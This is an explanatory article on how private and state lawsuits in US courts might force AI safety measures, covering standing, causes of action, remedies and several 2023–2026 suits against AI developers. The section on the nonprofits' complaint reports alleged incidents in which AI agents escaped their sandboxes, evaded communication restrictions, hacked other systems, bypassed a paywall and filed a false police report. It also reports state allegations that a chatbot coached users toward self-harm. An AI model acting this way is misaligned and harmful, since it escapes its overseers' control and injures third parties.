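# Private lawsuits to force AI safety measures in US courts

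## How a private lawsuit can lead to a safety requirement

Private individuals and organisations in the United States sometimes sue a company to make it design, test or sell a product more safely. AI companies now face such suits. In November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five leading developers from building or releasing new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

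Congress has not passed a general statute on the safety of AI models, but a judge can act without one. Someone must first bring a dispute, and the judge must decide it under existing law, which courts can extend a little. Federal courts mostly hear disputes about federal law and larger disputes between residents of different states. State courts hear nearly everything else, including most claims about accidents, dangerous products and unfair business practices.

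### The course of a civil case

The plaintiff, the party who sues, begins by filing a complaint against the defendant. In it, according to the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, she describes her injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has power to hear the case and asks for relief.

A defendant with good lawyers will usually try to end the case at this stage with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the case should stop before anyone weighs evidence, for instance because the plaintiff has no personal stake or because the law recognises no such claim. The nearest equivalent in California is a demurrer, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff should lose even if everything in her complaint is true. California Courts' *Motions and cross-complaints* warns defendants that winning a demurrer may not help much, because the plaintiff can often amend the complaint and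 come back with a stronger one. News that a company has won a demurrer therefore may not mean that the case is over.

If the court does not dismiss the complaint, the parties normally go through discovery, in which they must exchange relevant documents and witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath. According to a U.S. Courts guide for journalists, the "overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial. Either a judge decides or dismisses the case, or the parties reach a settlement, which resolves the dispute on terms they agree to.

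A plaintiff who wins may receive money (damages) or a court order to do something or stop doing it (an injunction). Courts can also issue such orders before trial. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but it lasts at most 14 days. A preliminary injunction can last until trial, and a permanent one follows a win at trial. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, may release several models before a trial starts, so the preliminary stage could matter more than the final judgment.

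Some decisions also set a precedent, which is a ruling that other courts follow in later cases. A trial judge's ruling generally binds only the parties, but a decision by a state's highest court binds every lower court in that state.

### Four questions that people often confuse

A private lawsuit raises four questions: whether this plaintiff may sue (standing), whether any law gives her a claim (cause of action), whether she has proved it (the merits), and what the court may order (the remedy).

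In *Davis v. Passman* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court corrected an appeals court that had confused standing with having a cause of action. Shirley Davis worked for a Louisiana congressman, Otto Passman, who dismissed her in 1974 and wrote that her job had to go to a man. The appeals court ruled that she had no cause of action, partly because it thought her injury less direct than that of a man whom federal agents had arrested and searched without good grounds. The Supreme Court answered that the nature of her injury was relevant to standing, which she plainly had. Whether she had a cause of action depended on whether people in her position may use the courts to enforce the right she relied on. The Court held that they may, then considered the remedy separately. Passman had left Congress by then, so no judge could give Davis her job back, and money was the only remedy left. The Court expressed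 no view on the merits, including whether Passman had some lawful justification. The justices have since become far less willing to find claims for damages in the Constitution itself, but judges still distinguish between standing, cause of action, remedy and the merits.

A hypothetical plaintiff, Elena Ortiz, runs a small medical clinic in Sacramento and keeps patient records on the clinic's own server. An AI company based in San Francisco is about to release a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Ortiz fears that someone will use it to break into the clinic's server, and she wants a court to order safeguards before the release.

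Ortiz's immediate difficulty is standing, at least in federal court, where she needs an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, personal, and actual or imminent. Nobody has attacked her clinic yet, so she can only point to a risk. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, a 2021 case about misleading entries in consumers' credit files, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial enough. The justices were persuaded that a risk alone cannot support a claim for damages, and 6,332 people whose risk had never materialised lost on that ground. Ortiz is seeking an injunction, which is the right kind of relief, but she still has to show that the risk to her own clinic is imminent and substantial enough.

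If she manages it, she then needs a cause of action. Suppose her state has a statute requiring developers to test models for hacking ability, and the company skipped the tests. Even if the statute protects her, Ortiz may not be able to sue over this, because the legislature may have left enforcement to officials. In *Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled a 1970 federal law that created a corporation to protect investors. Congress meant the law to benefit investors, but only the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, could go to court to make the corporation do its duty.

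If the statute gives private persons a right to sue over violations, called a private right of action, the court can consider the merits of Ortiz's claim. She must then show that her claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The company might reply that it ran the tests under another name.

Even if the plaintiff wins on all of this, she may not get her safeguards. The judge might declare that the company broke the law but decline to issue an injunction, which has its own requirements. The Supreme Court noted in *Davis* that a plaintiff can have a cause of action and get no relief at all.

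A plaintiff who waits until she has been harmed has less trouble with standing but more with causation. If a hacker does break in and Ortiz spends $80,000 on repairs, she can establish standing much more easily. She can also try a claim for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, which ordinarily requires harm that has already happened. But the merits are harder, because she has to prove that the hacker used this company's model and that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the attack. Even if she wins, the natural remedy is now damages, which the company can pay without changing the model.

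### Why federal and state courts can disagree about standing

The federal rule comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to actual cases and controversies. It does not bind state courts, so they may hear suits that a federal court would dismiss. In *ASARCO Inc. v. Kadish* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1989), some Arizona taxpayers and an association of about 20,000 schoolteachers had sued in state court over a statute that let the state lease mineral land cheaply, although the land was supposed to earn money for schools. Four justices concluded that a federal trial court would have dismissed the suit at the outset, because nobody could say whether higher lease payments would lower anyone's taxes or raise a teacher's salary. That depended on what state officials did with the money.

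The Arizona courts were still free to hear the case, and the state's supreme court ruled for the taxpayers and teachers. Mining companies that stood to lose their leases asked the US Supreme Court to review that ruling. The threatened loss gave the companies standing under Article III, so the Court took the case, and they lost again. The original plaintiffs thus won a Supreme Court decision that they could not have obtained by starting in federal court. The justices acknowledged this paradox and accepted it out of deference to the states.

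Each state decides who can sue in its courts. *Standing Requirements in California Law*, by the lawyers Suh and Smith (2022), described California's courts as generally "wide open", even to people without an injury that federal law would recognise. In autumn 2022, however, a California appeals court held in *Limon v. Circle K Stores* that a plaintiff suing under a federal credit-reporting statute needs a concrete injury.

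This can go badly for a plaintiff, as it did in the California Court of Appeal case *Muha v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc.* (2024). Wisconsin residents sued the credit bureau Experian in California because their credit reports lacked a notice that the federal statute requires. Experian moved the case to federal court, as a defendant often can when a claim rests on federal law. To get back to state court, the plaintiffs argued that they had no federal standing because they had suffered no consequences from the omission. The federal judge agreed and returned the case. The state judges then followed *Limon* and ruled that the same admission barred the suit in state court too.

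In a class action against the company CRST, another panel of the California Court of Appeal rejected *Limon* and held that plaintiffs can sue under the same federal statute in California's courts without showing a concrete injury. One panel does not bind another, so the split can last until the state's supreme court resolves it. Bennett finds that state courts around the country are similarly divided over federal claims that federal courts will not hear.

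Whether someone who has not been injured can sue in state court depends largely on the wording of the statute. Even the *Muha* judges accepted that California's legislature may authorise public-interest suits by people whom the violation has not injured. *No Actual Harm Required* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that in January 2026 a California appeals court let more than 100 tenants sue over missing disclosures in background checks, although none of them alleged any harm, because the state statute sets a minimum recovery of $10,000. Three of the tenants also sued under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Those claims failed because a private plaintiff under the UCL must have lost money or property, and the $41.50 application fee did not count, since the tenants had received the screening they paid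 for. If Ortiz stays in state court, the wording of the statute she sues under may decide whether fear of an attack is enough.

### Private enforcement, public enforcement and citizen suits

An attorney general, the chief legal officer of a state or of the federal government, can sue a company on the public's behalf without having suffered any harm, and so can some regulatory agencies. But officials have limited staff and their own priorities, so legislatures sometimes recruit private plaintiffs as well. California lawmakers, for example, set the minimum recovery under the state's background-check statute at $300 in 1975 and later raised it to $10,000 so that people with no measurable loss would still have a reason to sue.

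Business groups object on principle to letting uninjured plaintiffs sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Litigation Whack-a-Mole* sets out a reading of *TransUnion* under which enforcing federal law for the public at large belongs to the President, and Congress may not give uninjured private plaintiffs a right to sue. If courts adopted that reading, uninjured plaintiffs could not bring federal claims in state court either. State-law claims would be unaffected.

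A citizen suit is brought under a statute that lets private persons enforce a public regulation against a violator or an agency, though people often use the term more loosely for any lawsuit with a public purpose. The best-known examples are in federal environmental law. If a factory's permit limits its emissions, a neighbour can sue over a breach, and the judge compares the factory's emissions with that limit. In federal court, the neighbour must still have standing.

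A public-interest suit is a suit brought mainly to change conduct that affects the public, whatever its legal basis. The November 2026 suit against the AI companies is an example. Many public-interest plaintiffs have no permit or numerical limit to point to. They must instead persuade a judge that a general duty, such as the duty to take reasonable care, requires the particular safety measure they want, which is much harder.

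### From a lawsuit to a safety standard

An injunction is the most direct way to get a safety measure. If Ortiz wins one, the company must add the safeguards or face penalties for contempt of court. The order would not bind the company's competitors. Someone also has to describe the safeguards precisely enough for a judge to tell whether the company has complied.

A settlement can require more than a judge would order. A company might agree to outside testing, or to a delay before release, because agreeing costs less than continuing to fight. But according to the U.S. Courts, the terms of many settlements are not public, and often neither is the fact that the parties settled. A secret promise may well make one product safer, but other companies cannot adopt it as a standard and later plaintiffs cannot cite it.

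A precedent affects companies that nobody has sued. The classic American example is a 1932 decision about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*. Barges had sunk in a gale off New Jersey while under tow, and the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Although most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, a federal appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A similar ruling on testing AI models before release would warn every developer that it could be held liable for not testing.

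Companies know that precedent matters and try to shape it. The *Muha* judges published their opinion, which made it citable in later cases, only after Trader Joe's, a grocery chain that was not a party, asked them to. Settlements can prevent a precedent, because a case that settles produces no ruling. The Supreme Court of California's *Summary of Cases Accepted and Related Actions* (2026) lists a restaurant case in which the court dropped its review that February because the parties had settled. That settlement had little effect on the law, because the court had only been holding the case until it decided another. But a company that fears a bad precedent can sometimes avoid one by paying to settle, and an individual plaintiff who needs the money has good reason to accept.

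The prospect of damages can change a developer's behavior even if no court ever rules. If a developer estimates a 2% chance each year that its model will enable an attack for which it would owe $500 million, its expected cost is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $4 million a year and halves that chance would save $5 million a year in expected damages, so it is worth buying. But if victims could trace only one in ten such attacks to the model, the expected saving would fall to $500,000 and the safeguard would cost more than it saves, even though the danger is the same. The incentive also weakens for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has.

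Discovery can reveal what a company knew about a risk and what its staff proposed to do about it, but the public may not see this evidence. Journalists have no right to attend depositions, where witnesses testify before trial, and material that the parties exchange does not automatically enter the court record. It usually becomes public when a lawyer attaches it to a filing or uses it at trial, and a judge can seal it even then. Plaintiffs whose cases end on a motion to dismiss have often seen no documents.

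Lawsuits, even unsuccessful ones, can also put pressure on legislators. When a judge rules that a sympathetic plaintiff has no cause of action, the ruling exposes a gap in the law that a legislature could fill. Companies facing different rulings in different states may also come to prefer a single statute. But legislators can side with the defendants. After many American cities sued gun manufacturers, Congress passed a law in 2005 that barred most such claims.

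## Lawsuits asking courts to halt or restrain AI development

### The 2023 class actions against OpenAI

In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, sixteen people sued the company and its main investor, Microsoft, in federal court in San Francisco. The case is called *P.M. v. OpenAI* because the plaintiffs gave only their initials. They brought it as a class action on behalf of the millions of people whose writing and personal details OpenAI had allegedly scraped from the internet to train its models.

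The plaintiffs said that OpenAI had taken this material without permission or payment and had invaded their privacy. They sought an unusual remedy for these fairly conventional injuries, a temporary freeze on commercial access to OpenAI's products and on their commercial development until the company adopted a list of safeguards. Some safeguards addressed the injuries directly, such as a way for people to opt out of data collection. Others concerned AI safety in general, including an independent council that would have approved uses of the products in advance and technical measures to keep OpenAI's models from surpassing human intelligence and harming people.

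A judge who found that OpenAI had taken someone's data unlawfully could order the company to delete it or pay for it. It is much less clear how limiting machine intelligence would remedy a privacy violation. The plaintiffs withdrew the suit that September, so no judge had to rule on this question.

A second class action, later renamed *Cousart v. OpenAI*, largely repeated the claims, but this one led to a ruling. In May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the complaint, which ran to nearly 200 pages. So much of it was about the dangers of AI in general that he could hardly tell whether the plaintiffs had a valid legal claim, and he reminded them that a courtroom is not a town hall. They could have filed a shorter version but did not, and the case ended. Chhabria objected to the drafting, so we can't infer much from his ruling about whether a court could ever order a freeze. But discussing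 extinction at length can evidently hurt a complaint if the plaintiffs don't connect it to a particular claim.

### Musk's attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk instead sued to enforce a promise he said OpenAI had made at its founding. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity, gave it about $38 million, and left its board in 2018. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had broken a "founding agreement" by building closed, commercial products with Microsoft. He withdrew that suit in June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and filed a larger one in federal court in August.

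The theory behind *Musk v. OpenAI* is attractive to anyone who wants a safety requirement, because a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and that purpose can require more than the general law does. An ordinary company has no legal duty to put humanity ahead of its investors. The contract version of the theory was weak because nobody had signed a document called the founding agreement, and Musk had to piece one together from emails and OpenAI's founding papers. The charity version raised the question of who may enforce OpenAI's mission.

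A donor ordinarily may not sue over how a charity uses a gift. The money belongs to the charity, and in most states the attorney general polices its use. Otherwise any one of thousands of donors could sue over a charity's strategy. Musk argued that he had given his money for a specific purpose and so created a charitable trust, which binds the recipient to that purpose and which its creator can enforce. OpenAI answered that his gifts came with no such conditions. It also pointed out that much of the money had passed through intermediary charities, so it was no longer legally Musk's when OpenAI received it.

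In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence on whether a charitable trust existed too evenly balanced to justify blocking OpenAI's planned restructuring before trial. In January 2026 she let the case go to a jury, rejecting the argument that donors who give through intermediaries cannot sue to enforce a trust. She reasoned that such a rule would leave many charitable trusts with less enforcement.

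Musk then lost at trial in Oakland. An advisory jury found in May 2026 that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge adopted the finding. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken any promise. The ruling on donors came from a single trial judge, so it does not bind other courts.

Even if Musk had won, AI development would not have stopped, because he was mainly asking the court to change who controlled OpenAI and who profited from it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose authority to enforce the charity's purpose nobody disputed, negotiated over the same restructuring. In October 2025 they obtained commitments on safety oversight in return for not opposing it.

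### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic: the parties and the evidence

The four advocacy groups that sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026 want something much closer to a halt. They are the Irreplaceable Education Fund; Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose legal name is Future Tech Insights Inc. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The complaint lists seven defendants because the groups sued two legal entities each at OpenAI and SpaceX.

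Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the legal team. The team also includes Jason Harrow of the firm Gerstein Harrow and Tyler Whitmer of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by alleging that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their protected environments within OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out until days later. It also alleges that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data.

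The July incident is the best documented of these. The platform belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that OpenAI was running the agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation when they found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, Hugging Face has published its findings, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, have investigated parts of it. The companies will therefore have trouble dismissing it as speculation.

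But all five incidents involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The plaintiffs also cite reports that several of the companies were investigating further cases, eventually thousands of them. To justify an order against Google, Meta and SpaceX, the plaintiffs will probably need evidence about those companies' systems, or an argument that the same failures are bound to occur in any system of this kind.

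The plaintiffs' other main evidence is the companies' own warnings. This is a sensible choice because courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it, and a company would find it hard to dismiss its chief executive as an alarmist outsider. The plaintiffs quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Musk, now a defendant's chief executive, on "civilization destruction". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper that described human-level AI as plausible as early as 2030 and discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and they note that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has raised concerns about keeping humanity in control.

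These statements vary a lot in value as evidence. Altman made his in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, but his estimate covers the whole future of AI rather than the next model Anthropic trains. Two days before the suit, Anthropic warned investors in a stock-market filing that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. The filing is a recent, formal statement by a defendant, but securities law gives companies a strong reason to list every serious risk, so it is better evidence of how bad an incident could be than of how likely one is.

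### The injury, the legal theory and the order

None of the organisations that the agents allegedly attacked is a plaintiff. According to Swenson, the four nonprofits instead say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with threatened harms from the companies' models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) mentions this claim for Irreplaceable in particular. Because the suit relies on the UCL, it depends heavily on whether a court accepts diverted resources as a loss of money or property, the requirement that defeated the tenants' UCL claims.

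Plaintiffs often use the UCL to enforce rules found elsewhere in the law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches humans in most or all cognitive domains) or superintelligence
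- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The hacking is the practice closest to established law, because breaking into a computer is already a crime. The companies can still reply that they never intended the break-ins. No statute forbids building artificial general intelligence. The plaintiffs try to connect the practices to existing law by arguing that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs rely on both past incidents and potential future harm for this argument. Courts have not settled whether nuisance law and the UCL cover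 these practices.

News reports described the order in different ways. Claims Journal wrote that it would bar further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which sounds like a ban on any new version. EconoTimes and Hetzscholdt both give a narrower and more precise account. By their description, the plaintiffs want two prohibitions:

- The companies could not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than their most capable systems as of November 12, 2026.
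- The companies could not use AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research and development of more capable systems.

On this reading, the companies could keep selling their existing models. They could presumably also release a cheaper or faster model if it was no more capable than their best one on the filing date. The first prohibition covers development as well as release, so a company could not train a stronger model even for internal use. The second seems to let researchers use AI as an assistant, as long as a person directs the work. A judge would still need some way to measure capability and to tell assistance from autonomy.

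The nonprofits titled their complaint as one for injunctive relief and are not asking for damages. According to these accounts, the first prohibition they seek has no end date and no list of safeguards that would lift it, whereas the plaintiffs in *P.M.* wanted a pause until OpenAI met certain conditions. The nonprofits may see little point in proposing such conditions because they argue that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists.

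### Responses and prospects

The companies have given little indication of how they will defend themselves. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal carried, and the others did not immediately respond. On November 13, a day after the filing, Bot Mutiny found no response from any defendant in the case and no ruling. A defendant generally has 30 days from formal delivery of the complaint to respond or to move the case to federal court, so both deadlines fall in mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

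The companies would have difficulty moving this case to federal court. The plaintiffs rely on California law, so the companies have no federal claim to point to, unlike Experian in *Muha*. The other common basis for removal is that the parties reside in different states, but it is normally unavailable when a defendant is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco. The companies could try to argue that the case depends on an important question of federal law. If that worked and a federal judge then found that the nonprofits had no standing, the case would return to state court, as *Muha* did, and the companies would gain only a delay. A demurrer in state court looks like the more natural first move.

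In September 2026, before anyone had filed such a suit, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked attorneys whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, and they answered "not so fast". Hetzscholdt, who has analysed the 63-page complaint on his blog, finds the evidence of control problems substantial and increasingly persuasive, but thinks the case for this particular injunction is considerably harder to make. He argues that proving AI systems pose serious risks does not establish that the law authorises a court to suspend a whole category of technology.

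He also thinks the plaintiffs move too quickly from the fact that nobody fully understands these models to the conclusion that nobody can control them. Aircraft and medicines are not fully predictable either, and regulators allow them because people can test them, monitor them and limit the damage. This is a good objection to the general argument about black boxes, but a weaker one when applied to the July incident, in which the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions. The analogy also depends on a regulator that can ground an unsafe aircraft, and no regulator has equivalent power over the frontier AI companies.

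The plaintiffs' best argument may be that nobody else will act. They say in their complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 that calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks during training and deployment, but the accord has no mandatory timeline and no sanctions. The companies could cite the same accord to argue that elected officials are already addressing the problem and that a judge should leave it to them. The midterm elections slightly strengthen that argument because the Democrats who won control of Congress have stressed the need to regulate AI.

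### Similar requests from state governments

Several states have asked courts for comparable orders, and they don't have to show that they diverted staff time. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs brought the case under the state's deceptive-practices statute and wants an injunction against the alleged practices. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, the state also wants limits on the collection of children's data, an order against misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, and a finding that OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance. EPIC welcomed the suit, arguing that no law exempts AI.

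Most of these demands concerned an existing product, but Florida went further in September with a motion that would forbid OpenAI to build new models unless outsiders supervised the work. That motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, a spokesperson for OpenAI announced a pause in the training of its strongest models, to last until the company had added more safeguards. No judge had ordered the pause, and we can't tell from the timing how much the motion contributed to it, because OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the July incident.

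OpenAI's spokesperson added that safety policies should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". A company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. The nonprofits have partly addressed this objection by suing five developers at once, although other developers, including those in China, could continue.

In October eight more states sued OpenAI in courts around the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge may find this request easier to accept than an open-ended freeze, because OpenAI could in principle meet the condition and continue development, but the judge would then have to decide what counts as alignment.

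### A suit against slowing down

On September 18, 2026, eight weeks before the nonprofits sued, paying subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company for nearly the opposite reason. They allege that the companies' leaders entered into an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

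This is an antitrust claim. Competitors may not agree to hold back their products, just as they may not agree to fix prices, because customers then lose the benefit of competition. The subscribers have some legal advantages over the nonprofits, since antitrust law lets private parties sue and, as paying customers, they can at least try to show that they got less for their money.

The subscribers will have difficulty proving that an agreement exists. Executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything, and each company may have its own reasons for caution. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. The subscribers might present this request as evidence that the companies wanted to coordinate, but it is at least as consistent with a company believing it could not lawfully coordinate without permission.

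Both suits quote AI executives' warnings. The nonprofits argue that people who believe these warnings should not keep developing AI, while the subscribers suspect that the companies have already agreed to slow down. In theory, the companies could defeat both suits by showing that they are competing as hard as ever and that nothing in California law forbids doing so.

The subscribers' suit also makes the nonprofits' case harder to settle. If the five companies jointly promised to stop building more capable models, subscribers could cite that promise as the kind of agreement they had sued over. An injunction after a contested case would carry much less of this risk, because each company would be obeying a judge rather than making a deal with its rivals.

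## The three parts of standing in federal court

If the nonprofits had sued in federal court, they would have had to establish standing before the judge could rule on the merits, however strong their evidence of danger. Lawyers usually take the test from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Its first part is injury in fact, which Ortiz had trouble showing. The plaintiff must also be able to trace that injury to the defendant's conduct (causation), and the order she wants must be likely to relieve it (redressability).

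### What happened in *Lujan*

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior about projects that might threaten a protected species. In 1978 the government applied this duty to projects abroad, and in 1986 it limited the duty to the United States and the high seas. Conservation groups sued to restore the older rule.

The plaintiffs relied on the injuries of two members. Joyce Kelly had travelled to Egypt and seen the habitat of the Nile crocodile. She said American involvement in work on the Aswan High Dam would harm it. Amy Skilbred had visited the site of a US-funded development project in Sri Lanka and hoped to go back to see elephants and leopards. When asked in a deposition when she would return, she mentioned the civil war there and said, "Not next year, I will say."

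Six justices held that this was not enough. They accepted that wanting to watch an animal is an interest a court can protect, and they assumed that the projects threatened the species. But neither woman had shown that she would soon travel to see the animals. Justice Kennedy agreed, though he conceded that requiring them to buy plane tickets might seem trivial. People who live beside the damage can show injury much more easily. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Court accepted that neighbours had been injured because worry about pollution had stopped them from using a river.

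The groups also argued that anyone with an interest in seeing or studying an endangered species could sue over a threat to it anywhere. Justice Scalia replied that this would let someone who visits the elephants in the Bronx Zoo challenge a project in Sri Lanka. An AI researcher who sues because of her professional interest in safe development would probably face the same objection.

The plaintiff needs more proof of standing as the case goes on. General allegations may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but before trial she must produce sworn statements or other evidence of specific facts. A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction needs a "clear showing" that she is likely to establish every part of standing. A plaintiff trying to stop an imminent AI release would have to make that showing early, perhaps before seeing any of the company's documents.

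### Why Congress cannot create an injury by statute

The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue over a violation, and the appeals court in *Lujan* had treated this as enough for standing. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress can give people a cause of action but cannot remove the constitutional requirement that they have been harmed.

The justices applied this rule to a dispute between private parties in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016). Spokeo ran a search engine for information about people. Thomas Robins alleged that its profile of him wrongly described him as a well-off married father with a graduate degree. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal statute at issue in *Muha*, requires reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and allows individuals to sue. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the appeals court had asked whether the error affected Robins personally, but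 not whether it did him concrete harm. A concrete harm can be intangible, but it must be real, and the justices doubted, for example, that publishing someone's wrong postal code would hurt anyone. The appeals court later let Robins continue, reasoning that errors about his family, education and finances could matter to employers.

Judges decide whether an intangible harm is concrete partly by comparing it with harms that courts have traditionally heard. This comparison was important in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. TransUnion, a credit bureau, checked people's first and last names against a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after the check produced a false match. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

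The Court divided the class members by whether TransUnion had sent their alerts to anyone else. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 people to potential creditors. They had standing because their injury resembled defamation, in which someone damages a person's reputation by telling others something false. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but the evidence did not show that TransUnion had sent it to anyone. The majority compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a drawer. The Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* recounts that the justices acknowledged TransUnion might have released some of these reports at another point in the four-year class period, but the plaintiffs had to prove it and had not. Only Ramirez had standing on a separate claim about the format of letters that TransUnion had sent to the class.

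Four justices dissented. Justice Thomas argued that when a law gives a right to an individual rather than the public, violating that right has historically been enough of an injury to sue. The legal scholar Chemerinsky, in *What's Standing After TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, warned that private plaintiffs might no longer be able to enforce countless federal laws in federal court. This has happened with the law against printing too much of a customer's card number on a receipt. The Congressional Research Service's Legal Sidebar *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) reports that before *TransUnion*, one appeals court found no concrete harm when a receipt showed ten digits, while another found concrete harm when a receipt showed sixteen. Since *TransUnion*, judges have dismissed nearly all such cases.

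The majority worried that Congress could otherwise let anyone sue any company for breaking any federal law. But the rule makes it hard for private plaintiffs to enforce precautions, which are meant to be taken before anyone is hurt. Suppose Congress required AI companies to test models before release and let every American sue over a skipped test. Elena Ortiz, the clinic owner in Sacramento, would have a cause of action, but she would still lack federal standing unless she could show some harm or serious risk to herself.

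A carefully drafted statute could help Ortiz a little. Justice Kennedy wrote in *Lujan* that Congress may define new injuries and "articulate chains of causation", provided it identifies the injury and connects it to the people who may sue. A statute that described how untested hacking tools endanger medical records, and let clinics sue, would help her more than one that let everybody sue. The judge would still check that the danger to her clinic was real.

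### Harms that many people share

An injury can be personal even if many people share it. If a factory poisons a city's water, everyone who falls ill has standing. Federal courts refuse to hear generalized grievances, in which a plaintiff complains that someone is breaking the law but is affected only in the sense that everyone has an interest in the law being obeyed. In 1922 the Supreme Court turned away a citizen who objected to how the states had ratified the constitutional amendment giving women the vote, and in 1974 it turned away a taxpayer who wanted the government to publish the Central Intelligence Agency's spending.

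The distinction is harder to apply than it sounds, as *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) shows. A group of voters wanted the commission to classify a pro-Israel lobbying group as a political committee, which would have forced it to disclose its donors and spending. Like the taxpayer in 1974, they wanted information that millions of other people could have used, but they won on standing, six to three. Congress had passed a statute entitling voters to this kind of information, and the plaintiffs said the information would help them judge candidates. The Court held that a concrete harm can support standing even if it is widely shared. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the voters had suffered nothing that distinguished them from the rest of the public.

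*Akins* may offer AI plaintiffs a narrow way into federal court. If Congress required developers to publish safety results, a person who needed a missing report for a particular purpose could argue that the company had withheld information owed to her. The *TransUnion* majority distinguished laws that require disclosure to the public from the credit-reporting rules before it, but also suggested that a plaintiff must show some consequence of not having the information. Ortiz might say that she needed the results to decide whether to take her server offline. Winning would get her the report but would not require the company to adopt the safeguards.

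In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts, other states and private groups challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Five justices held that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were submerging its coast, much of which the state owned. The state had standing even though climate change was also harming everyone else.

The majority gave the state "special solicitude", partly because states gave up powers when they joined the union, so Massachusetts cannot negotiate a climate treaty with China. Massachusetts also had a procedural right, since the Clean Air Act allows challenges to this kind of refusal. A person with such a right does not have to meet the usual standards for how soon the harm will come or how likely a ruling is to prevent it. In *Lujan*, the Court gave the example of someone living next to the site of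 a planned dam, who may challenge the lack of an environmental study even if she cannot show that the study would stop the dam.

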